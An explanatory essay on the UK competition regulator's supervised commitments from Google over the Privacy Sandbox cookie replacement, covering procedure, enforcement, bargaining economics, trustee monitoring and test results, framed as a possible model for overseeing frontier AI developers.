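# Regulator-supervised commitments by dominant platforms as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

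## What a supervised commitment is and why both sides agree to one

In February 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, accepted legally binding promises from Google about Privacy Sandbox, the company's plan to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser with new advertising tools. A third-party cookie is a small file that a site other than the one a person is visiting stores in their browser. Advertisers use these cookies to recognise the person across sites. The CMA supervised Google's work under the promises until October 2025, when it ended them because Google had dropped the plan.

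A supervised commitment is a promise about future conduct that a company negotiates with a regulator, which then oversees whether the company keeps it. Competition regulators use these commitments to settle cases against powerful companies without ruling on whether they broke the law. The same method might suit frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers already make many promises about safety, but how much a promise constrains them depends largely on who supervises it and what happens if they break it.

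### Promises, decrees and rules

Five instruments are easy to confuse because each produces a written list of things a company will or will not do.

| Instrument | Where the terms come from | Who checks | What a breach leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge | The company writes and publishes them | No regulator | Criticism; the pledge has no legal force of its own |
| Non-statutory commitment | The company offers them to a regulator | The regulator | No direct sanction; the regulator can turn to a stronger power if it has one |
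| Binding commitment | The company offers them and the regulator accepts them in a formal decision | The regulator, sometimes with an independent monitor | A court order, a reopened investigation or, in newer UK cases, a fine |
| Consent decree | The company and a public authority agree them and a judge makes them a court order | The authority and the court | Proceedings for contempt of court |
| Imposed rule | The regulator or legislature writes them | The regulator | A fine or an order |

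A supervised commitment can be non-statutory or, like Google's Privacy Sandbox promises, binding. Steptoe's *Are commitments gaining favor in UK cartel cases* likens UK binding commitments to American consent decrees, and they are similar from the company's side, since under both it negotiates, admits nothing and accepts enforceable duties. But a company that breaks a consent decree is already disobeying a court, whereas if it breaks a UK binding commitment, the regulator must first decide whether to go to court.

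A regulator can impose a rule without the company's agreement. Since 2025 the CMA has been able to write conduct requirements for digital companies it has designated as having strategic market status, a label for the most powerful firms. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 10% of global turnover, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table*. This literature uses the term "reserve power" for a stronger measure that the regulator can use if negotiation or compliance fails, such as an imposed rule, a fine or a court order.

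### The procedure under section 31A

The legal basis for Google's promises is section 31A of the *Competition Act 1998*. The Act forbids a company from abusing a dominant position by shutting out rivals or exploiting customers. A company is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of its competitors and customers, which is lawful in itself.

A case starts when the CMA opens an investigation, which it may do once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. The CMA raised concerns about Google's Privacy Sandbox in a July 2020 study of digital advertising. Complaints followed that autumn, including one from a group now called Movement for an Open Web, and the CMA opened its case on 7 January 2021. It suspected that Google, probably dominant in web browsers, would deny tracking data to rival advertising businesses while keeping it for itself, favour its own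 advertising services, and leave Chrome users without a real choice about how their data was used.

If the company shows interest in a deal, the CMA sends it a summary of its competition concerns. It is shorter than the Statement of Objections, the formal charge sheet in a case heading for a ruling. The summary gives the concerns and the main facts behind them, but generally not detail on where those facts came from, according to the CMA's procedural guidance (2024). Google received its summary on 12 February 2021, five weeks into the case.

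The company has to make the offer, though the CMA can ask whether one is likely and say what it would need to contain. A company may offer commitments any time before a decision on infringement, but the CMA is unlikely to accept them very late, for example after it has considered the company's reply to a Statement of Objections. Google sent a draft on 31 March 2021 and a formal offer on 28 May, without conceding anything about the legality of its plans.

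The CMA must then consult the people whom the commitments would affect and give them at least 11 working days to respond. If the company significantly changes its offer, the CMA must give them at least six more. The CMA consulted twice in the Google case, in June and November 2021. According to its *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022), the responses showed that the commitments needed strengthening in several areas. Google made its final offer on 4 February 2022. The CMA accepted it for a term of six years a week later, thirteen months after opening the case.

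Once the CMA accepts commitments, it has to stop investigating the conduct they cover, and it cannot find an infringement or issue interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious damage while a case runs. It can resume the investigation if there is a material change of circumstances, or if it reasonably suspects that the company has broken a term or provided information that was incomplete, false or misleading in some important respect. If the resumed case ends in a decision, the commitments are treated under the Act as released from that date, so the CMA cannot keep them in force after ruling on the same conduct.

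Either side may want to change the terms later. Under section 31A the CMA may accept a variation, or new commitments in place of the old, provided that the new terms address its current concerns. The company has to agree to any change, and the CMA has no power under this section to tighten the terms by itself. If the existing terms become too weak, the CMA's options are to persuade the company to accept stricter ones or to reopen the case.

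A regulator releases commitments when it formally ends them before their term expires. The CMA may do this at the company's request or where it has reasonable grounds for believing that its original concerns no longer arise. Under its guidance, the usual condition for granting a request is also that the concerns no longer arise, so in practice the same test applies in both cases. Rivals and customers have a right to comment on a proposed release but cannot veto it. Google asked for release on 7 May 2025. All fifteen respondents to the consultation opposed it, mostly because they feared that Google might revive the plan or restrict cookies in some other way. The CMA (2025) replied that it had no evidence of any such intention, and it released the commitments on 17 October.

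The CMA is likely to accept commitments only where the concerns are readily identifiable, the terms address them, and the company can carry out the terms properly and, if necessary, quickly. It is very unlikely to accept them for secret cartels or for a serious abuse of dominance, such as predatory pricing. It will not accept them where it would struggle to tell whether the company was complying or whether the terms were working, or where dropping the case would weaken deterrence. These tests have not changed since January 2019, so they also applied to the Google decision.

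Privacy Sandbox was an awkward fit because Google was still designing and testing its tools when the CMA accepted the commitments. The CMA acknowledged that the eventual effect on competition would depend on the final design, so it bound Google mainly to a process, through criteria for design decisions, consultation, reporting, and a standstill (a fixed pause for the regulator to examine the plan) before Google removed any cookies. Supervising such a process demands more of a regulator than checking that a company has deleted a clause from a contract, which is the sort of commitment the guidance seems mainly designed for. An agreement with an AI developer about models it has not yet trained would pose the same difficulty.

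### What each side gains and gives up

The company's largest gain is avoiding a finding of infringement. With such a finding, the CMA can order the company to stop the conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to £1 billion for a company with a turnover of £10 billion. The CMA may fine only an intentional or negligent infringement, and it must weigh the seriousness of the conduct and the need for deterrence.

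A ruling would also help anyone who wanted to sue. Steptoe gives the example of seven large British housebuilders that the CMA suspected of exchanging sensitive information about prices and buyer incentives. The CMA accepted commitments from them in October 2025 and made no finding against them. They paid £100 million towards affordable housing and compliance work. Homebuyers can still claim damages, but they would have to prove for themselves that the companies broke the law, that this caused them a loss, and how large it was.

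Google had a further reason to settle. In November 2020, Movement for an Open Web had asked the CMA for interim measures, which could have frozen the project during the investigation. Once the CMA accepted the commitments, it could no longer impose such measures unless it had grounds to resume the case.

In accepting commitments, the regulator gives up a ruling. The CMA never decided whether Google's plans were an abuse, so nobody can cite the case as authority on how far a dominant browser company may redesign technology its rivals depend on. Other companies learn less about what the law allows, and they see a suspected offender avoid a fine. This is why the guidance rules out commitments where a decision is needed for deterrence.

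In return, the regulator gets a faster and more certain result. A full case can run for years, the company can appeal, and the regulator can lose. A case against Google would also have been difficult because Google had announced the removal of cookies but had not carried it out, so most of the harm the CMA feared was still in the future. An infringement decision is poorly suited to influencing a product that is still in development. Commitments gave the CMA a role in the design process, which a fine would not have done.

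### What the CMA could do about a breach

In 2022 the CMA could respond to a broken commitment in two ways. Under section 31E of the Act, it could ask a court to order the company to fix the breach by a set date. The court could direct the order at the company's officers as well as the company, and could make a responsible officer pay the costs. The CMA could also reopen the investigation and work towards an infringement decision, which could lead to the 10% fine. It could not fine the company for the breach itself. The company risked a financial penalty only if it then defied the court or if the CMA won the underlying case.

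The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 filled that gap from 1 January 2025. The CMA can now fine a company that breaks its commitments without reasonable excuse, and it doesn't need a court order first. The fine can be a fixed sum of up to 5% of turnover, a daily sum of up to 5% of daily turnover, or both. The same invented company with a turnover of £10 billion would face a fixed fine of up to £500 million and a daily fine of up to about £1.4 million. The daily fine cannot cover days before the CMA serves a provisional notice, and it normally stops accruing when the company complies. Before the CMA accepts any commitments, it must also tell the company about the possible consequences of a breach.

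The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2024* (2024) exempt commitments that the CMA accepted before 2025, and any later variations of them, from the new fines. Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments were therefore exempt, and redrafting them in 2025 would not have changed that.

### The bargain as arithmetic

Environmental economists have studied most closely why a company would volunteer for such commitments, because governments often invite polluters to cut emissions voluntarily while keeping the option to legislate. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled a polluter that negotiates under the threat of legislation. They followed it with *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

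The core of the reasoning fits on one line. Let *C* be what the stronger measure would cost the company, and *p* the probability that the regulator or legislature imposes it if there is no deal. A company that refuses to negotiate expects to lose *p* × *C*. It will therefore accept terms with a cost *x* only if

*x* ≤ *p* × *C*.

Suppose the measure would cost the company 100 and has a 40% chance of happening. The company will then accept terms that cost it up to 40. If the chance is only 10%, it will accept terms that cost up to 10, a quarter as much, even though the measure is just as severe.

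The regulator also has a minimum it will accept. Suppose that each unit of cost to the company buys one unit of public benefit, and that pursuing the measure would cost the regulator 5. At a 40% chance of success, pursuing it is worth 40 − 5 = 35 to the regulator, so any terms between 35 and 40 leave both sides better off than a fight. The range widens if the company can find a cheaper way to deliver the same benefit. In their single-firm model, Segerson and Miceli found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists. When legislation is more likely, the agreement generally cuts pollution more, but a weak threat can produce an agreement that both sides prefer and that achieves very little. The fact that a company has signed is therefore poor evidence that the terms are demanding.

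Legal costs, management time, private damages claims and a dislike of uncertainty, which the simple version omits, would all raise the company's ceiling. A company that prefers a certain loss of 45 to a 40% chance of losing 100 will sign a commitment that costs it 45.

The company can also try to change the probability. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models it as the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby to influence the legislature. Agreements that improve welfare still emerge in that model, and they are more efficient than the pollution quota that serves as the threat. But with the invented numbers, a company that could lower the chance of the measure from 40% to 10% would cut its expected cost by 30, so it would have reason to spend up to 30 on lobbying.

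Bargaining with several companies is harder because, if the threat is a law for the whole industry, each firm would like the others to make the sacrifices that prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Section 31A mostly avoids the problem because the CMA investigates a named company, which cannot rely on its rivals' good behaviour to end the investigation. A government that bargained with half a dozen AI developers at once, with a general AI law as its threat, would face the full problem.

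How far these models apply to competition cases is a matter of judgement. They concern pollution, where both the cost and the result are fairly easy to measure, and nobody outside Google knows what value it put on *p* or *C* in 2021. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reports that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat, but also notes that threats raise problems that financial incentives do not, including timing.

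### When the threat fades after signing

The inequality describes conditions on the day of signing. The company bears most of the cost afterwards, and by then the threat may have weakened. A new government may lose interest, a court may narrow the regulator's powers, or the regulator may move its staff to other work.

Suppose the company signed when the chance of the measure was 40%, on terms that cost it 40, and the chance then falls to 10%. The company would not sign those terms today, so whether it keeps to them depends on what a breach would cost. If the regulator is certain to notice a breach and responds by reviving the original case, the company saves 40 by not complying but faces an expected loss of 10 from that case. A penalty for the breach itself has to make up the other 30. If the regulator has only an even chance of detecting and proving the breach, the penalty has to be 70,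 so that the company faces a 50% chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 40. If the chance of the measure had stayed at 40% and detection were certain, no separate penalty would be necessary.

A court order of the kind available in 2022 does little to deter a company from breaking its commitments, because it only makes a company that is caught do what it had already promised and pay legal costs. If the chance of detection is one half, a company that breaks its commitments expects to pay about half as much as one that complies, and it also gains time. The fines introduced in 2025 can make a breach cost more than compliance.

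Real companies have other reasons to keep their commitments. Google deals with the CMA on many matters besides cookies, and a proven breach would have damaged its position in all of them. But for the more than three and a half years that its Privacy Sandbox commitments were in force, Google faced no direct fine for breaking them. The strongest formal sanction was a reopened investigation, which was a serious threat only while Google still planned to remove the cookies.

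## What Google promised over the Privacy Sandbox

When someone opens a news site, their browser usually fetches parts of the page, such as ads, images and social media buttons, from other companies. Each of those companies can store a third-party cookie in the browser. If the person later visits a shoe shop that uses one of the same advertising companies, the browser sends the cookie back to that company, which can then tell that both visits came from the same browser. Over thousands of sites, the company builds a record of what the person reads and buys.

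Advertisers use these records to choose who sees an ad. They can pick people by interest or target people who have already visited their site (retargeting). They can also check whether someone who saw an ad later bought the product, and avoid showing one person the same ad too often.

Publishers, meaning websites that sell advertising space, earn more when the advertiser knows something about the visitor. The CMA analysed UK data from a randomised trial that Google had run, and found that publishers without third-party cookies earned about 70% less per page view in the short term when competing with publishers that still had them. The loss would probably be smaller if every publisher lost cookies at once, but the CMA worried that Google would lose much less than everyone else.

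Chrome accounted for 49% of UK page views in 2021, and Apple's Safari for 34%. Safari and Mozilla's Firefox already blocked third-party cookies by default, so Chrome was the main browser where those cookies still worked.

### What Google planned to put in their place

Google announced the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019, and in January 2020 it said that it intended to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. Its replacement tools would have moved much of the work from advertising companies' own systems into the browser. The main ones were:

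- Topics, for advertising by interest. Each week Chrome would work out a person's top five topics from a list of 350. An advertising company could then learn up to three of them, one from each of the previous three weeks. Topics replaced an earlier design, FLoC, which sorted people with similar browsing histories into groups.
- FLEDGE, for retargeting. A shoe shop could have the browser remember that its owner had looked at running shoes. When the person later opened a news site, the browser would run an auction for the ad space on the person's own device.
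- Attribution Reporting, for measuring results. The browser would record that someone had seen an ad and later bought the product. It would then send a delayed report that did not identify the person, with some random data mixed in to protect privacy.

Google also wanted to block other ways of recognising people. A proposal called Gnatcatcher would hide a browser's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. Another, the Privacy Budget, would limit how many technical details a website could collect about a browser, because a site can often recognise a browser from the combination.

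### What worried the CMA

Google owned the Chrome browser and competed with the companies that depended on it. The CMA estimated that Google had more than 90% of both UK search advertising and the market for the software that publishers use to choose which ad to show. Google's two buying tools handled 50–60%, by value, of the display ads that advertisers bought through such tools.

The CMA feared that rivals would lose the ability to track users while Google kept it. Topics and the other tools might be poor substitutes for cookies, and Google would need them less because it had so much data of its own. It could already use a signed-in person's searches to choose the ads they saw on YouTube, without third-party cookies. It could also draw on Chrome browsing history and on Google Analytics, which many websites use to study their visitors. Google told the CMA that its internal policies limited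 some of these uses. The CMA gave this little weight because Google could change the policies, and had previously changed its privacy policy to combine more of its users' data.

It also feared that Google would favour its own advertising business, a practice competition lawyers call self-preferencing. If Chrome ran ad auctions and counted sales, Google could design either process to suit its own services, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. Advertisers can replace a company that measures their ads, but they cannot choose which browser their customers use.

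The CMA was concerned that Chrome's users might have too little choice. Google had not decided whether to let them turn third-party cookies back on, as they could in Safari and Firefox. They might also have had little control over how the new tools used their browsing history.

The underlying problem was that only Google knew how it would judge the designs and what its tests had found. In January 2021 it said that advertisers using FLoC could expect at least 95% of the sales or other results per dollar that they got with cookies. Some companies complained that Google published too little evidence for outsiders to assess such claims. Google dropped FLoC a year after making the claim. The CMA's preliminary view was that Google's announcements were themselves likely to be an abuse of dominance, because they led other companies to expect weaker competition and to start changing their businesses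 before Google had settled what would replace cookies.

### What the consultations added

The CMA's *Notice of intention to accept commitments offered by Google* (2021) provisionally found Google's first formal offer, made that May, acceptable. The June consultation drew 45 responses from 41 respondents, including advertisers, publishers, advertising technology companies and academics. Most welcomed the offer, but almost all wanted changes.

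The CMA's *Notice of intention to accept modified commitments offered by Google*, published in November 2021, set out a stricter version of the commitments. This second consultation drew 29 responses and led only to minor clarifications. The CMA accepted the commitments on 11 February 2022.

| Subject | First offer, May 2021 | Final text, February 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks on data use and self-preferencing | Google monitors itself and reports each quarter | An independent trustee also checks and reports each quarter |
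| Testing | Covers the replacements for cookies | Covers every Privacy Sandbox change that a quantitative test can measure |
| Outside feedback | Google consults, but does not have to publish a procedure | Google publishes a procedure and reports on how it has used the comments |
| Other limits on tracking | No restriction on introducing them before cookie removal | Google holds back the Privacy Budget, and Gnatcatcher has to wait for reasonable efforts to help sites fight spam and fraud |
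| Limits on personal data | Do not prevent "indirect use" | No exemption for indirect use |
| Rivals' confidential information | Google may not use it in a way that distorts competition | Google may use it only for the purpose for which the rival provided it |
| Term | Two years after cookie removal or five years after acceptance, whichever comes first | Six years after acceptance |

The trustee was probably the most important addition, because under the first offer the CMA would have relied largely on Google's own account of what happened inside the company, although it could have asked for documents. The consultations did not change the length of the standstill.

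### Designing the tools in the open

If Google breached any clause, the CMA could reopen its investigation or seek a court order. Some clauses also provided for disagreements in which Google had not broken any promise.

The CMA's *Google Commitments Offer* (2022) lists five factors that Google had to take into account when designing and judging its tools:

- privacy and compliance with data protection law
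- competition in digital advertising, especially between Google and others
- the effect on publishers and advertisers, including publishers' revenue
- the experience of users, including their control over their data
- technical feasibility, complexity and cost to Google

The commitments do not rank these factors, so Google could have defended a design that was good for privacy and bad for publishers. But it also had to design the tools in line with their overall purpose of addressing the CMA's three concerns. Google had to record how it applied the factors to key decisions, and the trustee reviewed those records.

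Google also had to publish its expected timetable, quarter by quarter, keep it up to date, and give publishers and advertising companies enough notice to influence the tools and adapt their businesses. It had to consider their reasonable suggestions, though it did not have to adopt them, and explain to the CMA every quarter what it had done about them. Outsiders could see whether Google had published its plans, and those who thought Google was ignoring them could complain to the CMA.

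Google published the first of these publications, a blog post titled *The path forward with the Privacy Sandbox*, on the day the CMA accepted the commitments. In it, Google also said it would apply the commitments worldwide. They covered Chrome but not a similar project for Android phones, which Google announced five days later. Google told the CMA that it intended to apply the same principles to Android voluntarily, and the CMA (2022) said it would monitor this. The Android promise was therefore much like a non-statutory commitment, because the CMA could monitor what Google did but could not enforce the promise.

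### The CMA's part in design and testing

Google and the CMA had to meet at least monthly until Google removed the cookies. Google had to tell the CMA, without being asked, about any change that mattered to the purpose of the commitments. If the CMA objected, Google had to work "without delay" to resolve the problem and report how it had responded.

If the CMA raised a concern in writing and could not resolve it with Google within 20 working days, it could resume its case under section 31B(4) of the Competition Act. But it could do so only if one of the Act's conditions was met, such as a material change of circumstances or a suspected breach, and a good-faith disagreement about how Topics should work does not obviously meet any of them. The CMA had a strong position in design discussions, but it could not order Google to change a tool.

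The rules on testing were more specific. Google had to seek the CMA's agreement on the design of every significant test, share the results and explain the data behind them. If the two could not agree, the CMA could tell Google how it wanted the test done, and Google had 20 working days to accept before the CMA could consider resuming the case. Google had to publish important results with enough detail about the method for other companies to judge them. It could leave its code and business secrets out of the published version, though it might have to show them to the CMA. Google could run other tests of its own design if it told the CMA in advance.

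Google's promise to users was weaker. Every quarter, it had to share with the CMA its plans for privacy settings and defaults, along with the user research behind them, and take the CMA's comments into account. Google did not have to offer any particular choice, such as a switch for turning third-party cookies back on. If the CMA was still dissatisfied, it could raise a written concern and start the same 20-day process.

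The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advised on privacy. Google acknowledged that the CMA would involve the ICO, and the CMA had to consult the ICO before formally objecting during the standstill. The ICO (2022) welcomed the commitments and said it had worked closely with the CMA. It gained no power to veto the tools or enforce the commitments, but data protection law still applied to Google in full.

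### Limits on data and self-preferencing

Paragraphs 25 to 27 restricted the data that Google could use to track people for advertising after Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies.

Under paragraph 25, Google could not use personal data from Chrome browsing history to target ads or measure their results, on its own sites or anyone else's. Paragraph 26 applied the same rule to personal data from its customers' Google Analytics accounts. Under paragraph 27, Google could not track people for ads on sites it did not own by using personal data from its own services, such as Search or Android, or about their activity on unrelated websites. Google could still use the data to fight spam and fraud.

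These terms left part of Google's advantage in place. Paragraph 27 did not apply to Google's own sites, so the company could have kept using searches to choose ads for YouTube. Publishers would have lost cookies while competing for advertisers with YouTube, which would still have had detailed information about its viewers. The CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023) noted that the restrictions also depended on the removal of cookies. Google never removed them, so the restrictions never took effect.

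The ban on self-preferencing, in paragraphs 30 and 31, applied from the start. Google could not design or introduce the tools in ways that distorted competition by favouring its own advertising products. When it removed a function from Chrome, its own advertising business had to lose it too. Until it removed the cookies, Google could not change its rules for customers of its main advertising products to restrict their use of rival tracking technologies. It could make an exception only where the law required it or in exceptional circumstances, which it had to discuss with the CMA. Once the cookies were removed, it had to warn the CMA before making any such change.

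Paragraph 33 forbade Google to get around any of the commitments, directly or indirectly, by acting or by failing to act. This clause would have mattered most if Google had followed the wording of the other terms while defeating their purpose. The CMA could act on a suspected breach of any of these limits without first going through the 20-day process.

### The trustee, the reports and the term

A monitoring trustee is an independent firm that checks compliance and reports to the regulator. Google chose and paid for the trustee, but the CMA had to approve the appointment and could later withdraw its approval. The CMA approved the Dutch bank ING on 23 March 2022, about six weeks after the commitments took effect. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, ING added a technical expert, S-RM Intelligence and Risk Consulting, only six months later,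 with the CMA's approval on 26 September. S-RM's job was to help ING with the most technical part of its work, which was following Google's data flows and understanding the effects on advertising markets.

ING monitored only the limits on data, the ban on self-preferencing, and any attempt to get around those two sets of terms. The CMA itself supervised testing, consultation and the standstill. Within its area, ING had fairly deep access:

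- It reviewed logs showing who had opened the relevant datasets, and had to list every access by Google's advertising systems or staff, with the reason.
- It checked how Google applied its guidelines on contact between the Chrome and advertising teams.
- It checked that the advertising organisation could not open a secure store for documents that other companies had marked confidential.
- It reviewed internal reports from Google staff about possible breaches.

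The CMA (2022) also asked ING to propose any measures that Google needed to take, and to report suspected breaches promptly, whether deliberate, reckless or accidental. ING could not order Google to do anything. Its influence came from reporting directly to the CMA, which also received any information that Google gave ING for its quarterly statements.

Within three working days of the end of each quarter, Google had to send the CMA its own report on its progress, timetable and handling of objections. The chief executive, or someone with delegated authority, had to sign a statement that each company giving the commitments had complied with the terms that ING monitored. If Google became aware of a breach of any commitment, it had five working days to tell the CMA. It could first take a reasonable time, normally no more than 10 working days, to decide whether the conduct was a breach, so the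 CMA might have waited three weeks to hear of a problem Google had already noticed. Google also had to fix breaches promptly and give the CMA any documents it requested for monitoring.

The commitments were due to run until February 2028. Google's first offer would have expired no later than two years after cookie removal, perhaps before the effects on competitors were clear.

### How Google could have removed the cookies

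In June 2021 Google said it could phase out third-party cookies over three months, starting in mid-2023. Suppose it had kept to this plan and wanted to start on 1 July 2023.

1. Google would have published the date well in advance and updated it if it changed.
2. It would have tested each tool separately, and then the tools together, to measure the full effect of losing cookies. It had to finish the combined tests before starting the standstill. Switching off cookies for a small sample of users would not have counted as removal if the purpose was testing. The CMA later took this view of Google's plan to disable them for 1% of Chrome users from early 2024.
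3. Google would have notified the CMA that it intended to remove the cookies, which would have started a standstill of at least 60 days. The latest possible date for this notice was 2 May 2023. But the CMA could extend the standstill to 120 days, so a cautious Google would have given notice by 3 March.
4. The CMA would have examined the test results. If it still had competition concerns, it would have consulted the ICO and then notified Google, which had to try to resolve them without delay.
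5. If the two sides had settled the concerns, Google could have started removing the cookies once the standstill ended. The limits on data would have applied from the point at which Chrome ended support for them.

The commitments defined removal of third-party cookies to include clearing them more often than every 90 days, so Google could not have avoided these steps by keeping cookies available but deleting them every few weeks.

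If the concerns had remained, the CMA could have resumed its investigation. Google had agreed in advance that unresolved concerns at this stage would count as a material change of circumstances, so the CMA would not have had to show separately that it had grounds to act. This put the CMA in a much stronger position than in an earlier argument about design.

Even then, the CMA did not have a simple veto. In its press release on the day of acceptance, it said Google would not remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied that its concerns had been addressed. Google described the promise more modestly in its blog post, as giving notice and waiting for feedback, which is closer to the clause. Google promised not to remove the cookies before the standstill ended, and the CMA could extend the standstill only once, by 60 days. If Google had still wanted to go ahead on day 121, the CMA would have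 needed interim measures to stop it quickly. To impose them, it would have had to show an urgent need to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest, and it had never decided whether the case met that test.

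## How the supervision of Google ran and why it ended

Google sent the CMA its first report under the commitments, covering three months, on 16 May 2022. ING, the monitoring trustee, sent a separate assessment of the same period. From that summer the reports followed calendar quarters.

The last quarter of 2023 shows how a cycle worked. Advertising companies and publishers commented on the tools to Google, or to the CMA if they wanted to stay anonymous. After the quarter ended, Google and ING sent in their reports. On 31 January 2024 the CMA published Google's report alongside its own update of more than 50 pages, which summarised outside complaints about the tools and gave the CMA's views. ING's conclusions took up about a page.

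The CMA published nine of these updates between July 2022 and November 2024. Companies that had complained could use them to check whether Google had responded and whether the regulator was satisfied, which would have been impossible if Google and the CMA had negotiated in private.

### What Google changed, and what it did not

One of the clearest examples of the CMA's influence, from the first year or so, concerns the User-Agent string, a line of text that Chrome sends each website to describe the browser and device. Trackers can use these details to recognise people, so Google planned to shorten the string and make websites request the missing details separately. The extra requests could slow other companies' advertising systems. According to the CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments implementation and what comes next* (2023), the regulator required Google to monitor the effects,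 including any delays, and report them publicly. By 2025 the CMA considered that the loss of information had been "limited or non-existent".

Google also changed First-Party Sets after hearing that smaller companies might be at a disadvantage. The feature let a company declare that several of its websites belonged together, so that Chrome would relax some privacy limits between them.

The CMA had less success with Google Ad Manager, Google's software for publishers that sell advertising space. Under Protected Audience, the new name for FLEDGE, several sellers could run auctions on the user's device, and one top-level seller would choose among the winners. The CMA was concerned that Ad Manager would refuse to take part unless it was the top-level seller. It listed this as a "potential concern" in three consecutive reports, the last in November 2024. But in its release decision, the CMA concluded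 that the issue had been outside its investigation all along, because the case concerned Chrome's market power, not Ad Manager's.

The CMA's case page records no breach of the commitments. ING, the trustee, reported no concerns in its first assessment, and in January 2025 the CMA said that ING had not informed it of any non-compliance. This is only modest evidence that Google behaved well. The data limits that ING monitored never took effect, so Google could not have broken them. The ban on self-preferencing did apply, but while cookies still worked, rivals did not depend on the new tools, so Google had little to gain by rigging them.

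### Testing Chrome without cookies

The CMA wanted other companies, not just Google, to test the tools. It published guidance in June and October 2023, and most of the testing took place in the first half of 2024.

Chrome assigned browsers to groups at random and labelled them so that advertising companies could tell the groups apart. Google (2024) used three groups in its own test:

- browsers with third-party cookies as usual (1% of Chrome traffic)
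- browsers without the cookies but with the new tools (0.75%)
- browsers with neither (0.25%)

Outside companies could also get more data from a larger group, with 7.5% of traffic, in which the cookies still worked but participants agreed to ignore them. But companies not taking part in the test could still use the cookies when bidding for the same advertising space, which could make the new tools look worse than they were.

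The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) covers results from Google and 23 outside testers. Ten of the outside testers had comparable figures for publishers' revenue per ad shown. With the new tools in place of cookies, that revenue fell in all ten cases, by 20% to 50%, with a median fall of 30%.

Garrett Johnson, a marketing researcher at Boston University, ran one of the larger experiments together with Shunto Kobayashi and Zhengrong Gu. It covered more than 200 million ad views and 5,000 publishers in the network of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for websites. *No Shade, But Does Anyone Still Care About The Privacy Sandbox?*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, gives the results for all three groups.

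The table shows average revenue per ad, with revenue from browsers that had cookies set at 100.

| Test | With cookies | New tools only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raptive's publishers | 100 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Google Ad Manager | 100 | 73 | about 70 |
| Google AdSense | 100 | 85 | about 83 |
| Median of ten outside testers | 100 | 70 | no comparable figure |

The last column for Google's two products is calculated from the CMA's estimate that the new tools recovered around 11% of the lost revenue per ad. In the same summary, the CMA also credits the tools with recovering 13 percentage points on Ad Manager, but that figure seems to refer to total revenue.

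The new tools therefore made little difference to publishers. On Raptive's sites they recovered 4.2% of the revenue lost without cookies, partly because the on-device auctions were slow and ads that don't load earn nothing. The recovery was higher in Europe, at about 22%, because more people there had already refused cookies, which gave advertising companies more reason to adopt the tools.

Criteo's *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* puts the loss much higher, at an average of 60% of publishers' revenue from Chrome. Criteo specialises in retargeting, which relies heavily on cookies, and had a commercial interest in keeping them. Its figures also include advertising space where Protected Audience was not yet working.

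The CMA's main worry was that Google would lose less than its rivals, and these results do not settle it. Google's tests on its own sites suggested a revenue loss of up to 10% for Search and 10% to 20% for YouTube. Search would have been well protected, but YouTube's loss was within the range for outside advertising companies. Two outside testers found that the share of spending through Google's selling tools roughly tripled. The CMA gave this little weight because few of Google's competitors had Protected Audience working at scale, so buyers in the test had few alternatives.

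All the numbers come from tests of unfinished tools on a small share of traffic. Many companies had not made the investment needed to sell ads to browsers without cookies, which probably reduced publishers' total revenue in that group. Google's *Learnings from Privacy Sandbox Testing* argues that bidding systems would improve once they had more cookieless traffic to learn from. But a number of advertising companies deliberately spent the same amount on each group, which would have hidden part of the fall in publishers' revenue. The CMA treated the results as a snapshot. They are good evidence that removing the cookies in mid-2024 would have hurt publishers, but much weaker evidence of how the tools would have performed after a few years of normal use.

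Outside the tests, most websites did not use the tools. Johnson and Neumann (2024), in *The advent of privacy-centric digital advertising*, measured adoption across almost 60,000 leading commercial websites. A later study by Johnson, which the CMA cited, found that fewer than 20% of sites had adopted Protected Audience auctions by September 2025. In April 2025, advertising companies were using Topics on 29.9% of the sites Johnson tracked, almost the same share as seven months earlier.

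### From a deadline to a prompt

Google first planned to remove the cookies by early 2022, and then from mid-2023. By early 2024 it was aiming for the end of that year, and the CMA's latest report gave Google reason to think it could meet that date, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Has Its Say; The IAB Probes The Privacy Sandbox, Too* (2024). But in April the CMA (2024) said Google needed to make further progress on the regulator's competition concerns before removing the cookies. Google moved the date again, to 2025.

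On 22 July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove cookies for everyone. It said Chrome would instead show a prompt asking users whether to keep or restrict them. Google published the results of its main test the same day.

The CMA considered the prompt another way of withdrawing cookies, even though users would make the choice. If most users restricted cookies, rivals would lose much of what they would have lost under the original plan. In AdExchanger's *The Kids Aren't Playing In The Privacy Sandbox*, an industry executive says the prompt could easily be as disruptive as full removal, or nearly so, depending on how Google designed it. The CMA asked for views over the summer. Advertising technology and publisher groups almost unanimously said that competition concerns remained, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*.

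The existing commitments did not fit the new plan well because their definition of removing cookies did not clearly cover a prompt. Google could arguably have launched one without giving notice or waiting out the standstill. The CMA could have tried to reopen its case on the ground that circumstances had changed, but in September 2024 it said that the commitments needed updating.

The two sides hoped to have a new version ready for public comment by the last quarter of 2024. In November they were still discussing what it should contain. In January 2025 the CMA published Google's quarterly report without an update of its own, because the talks were continuing.

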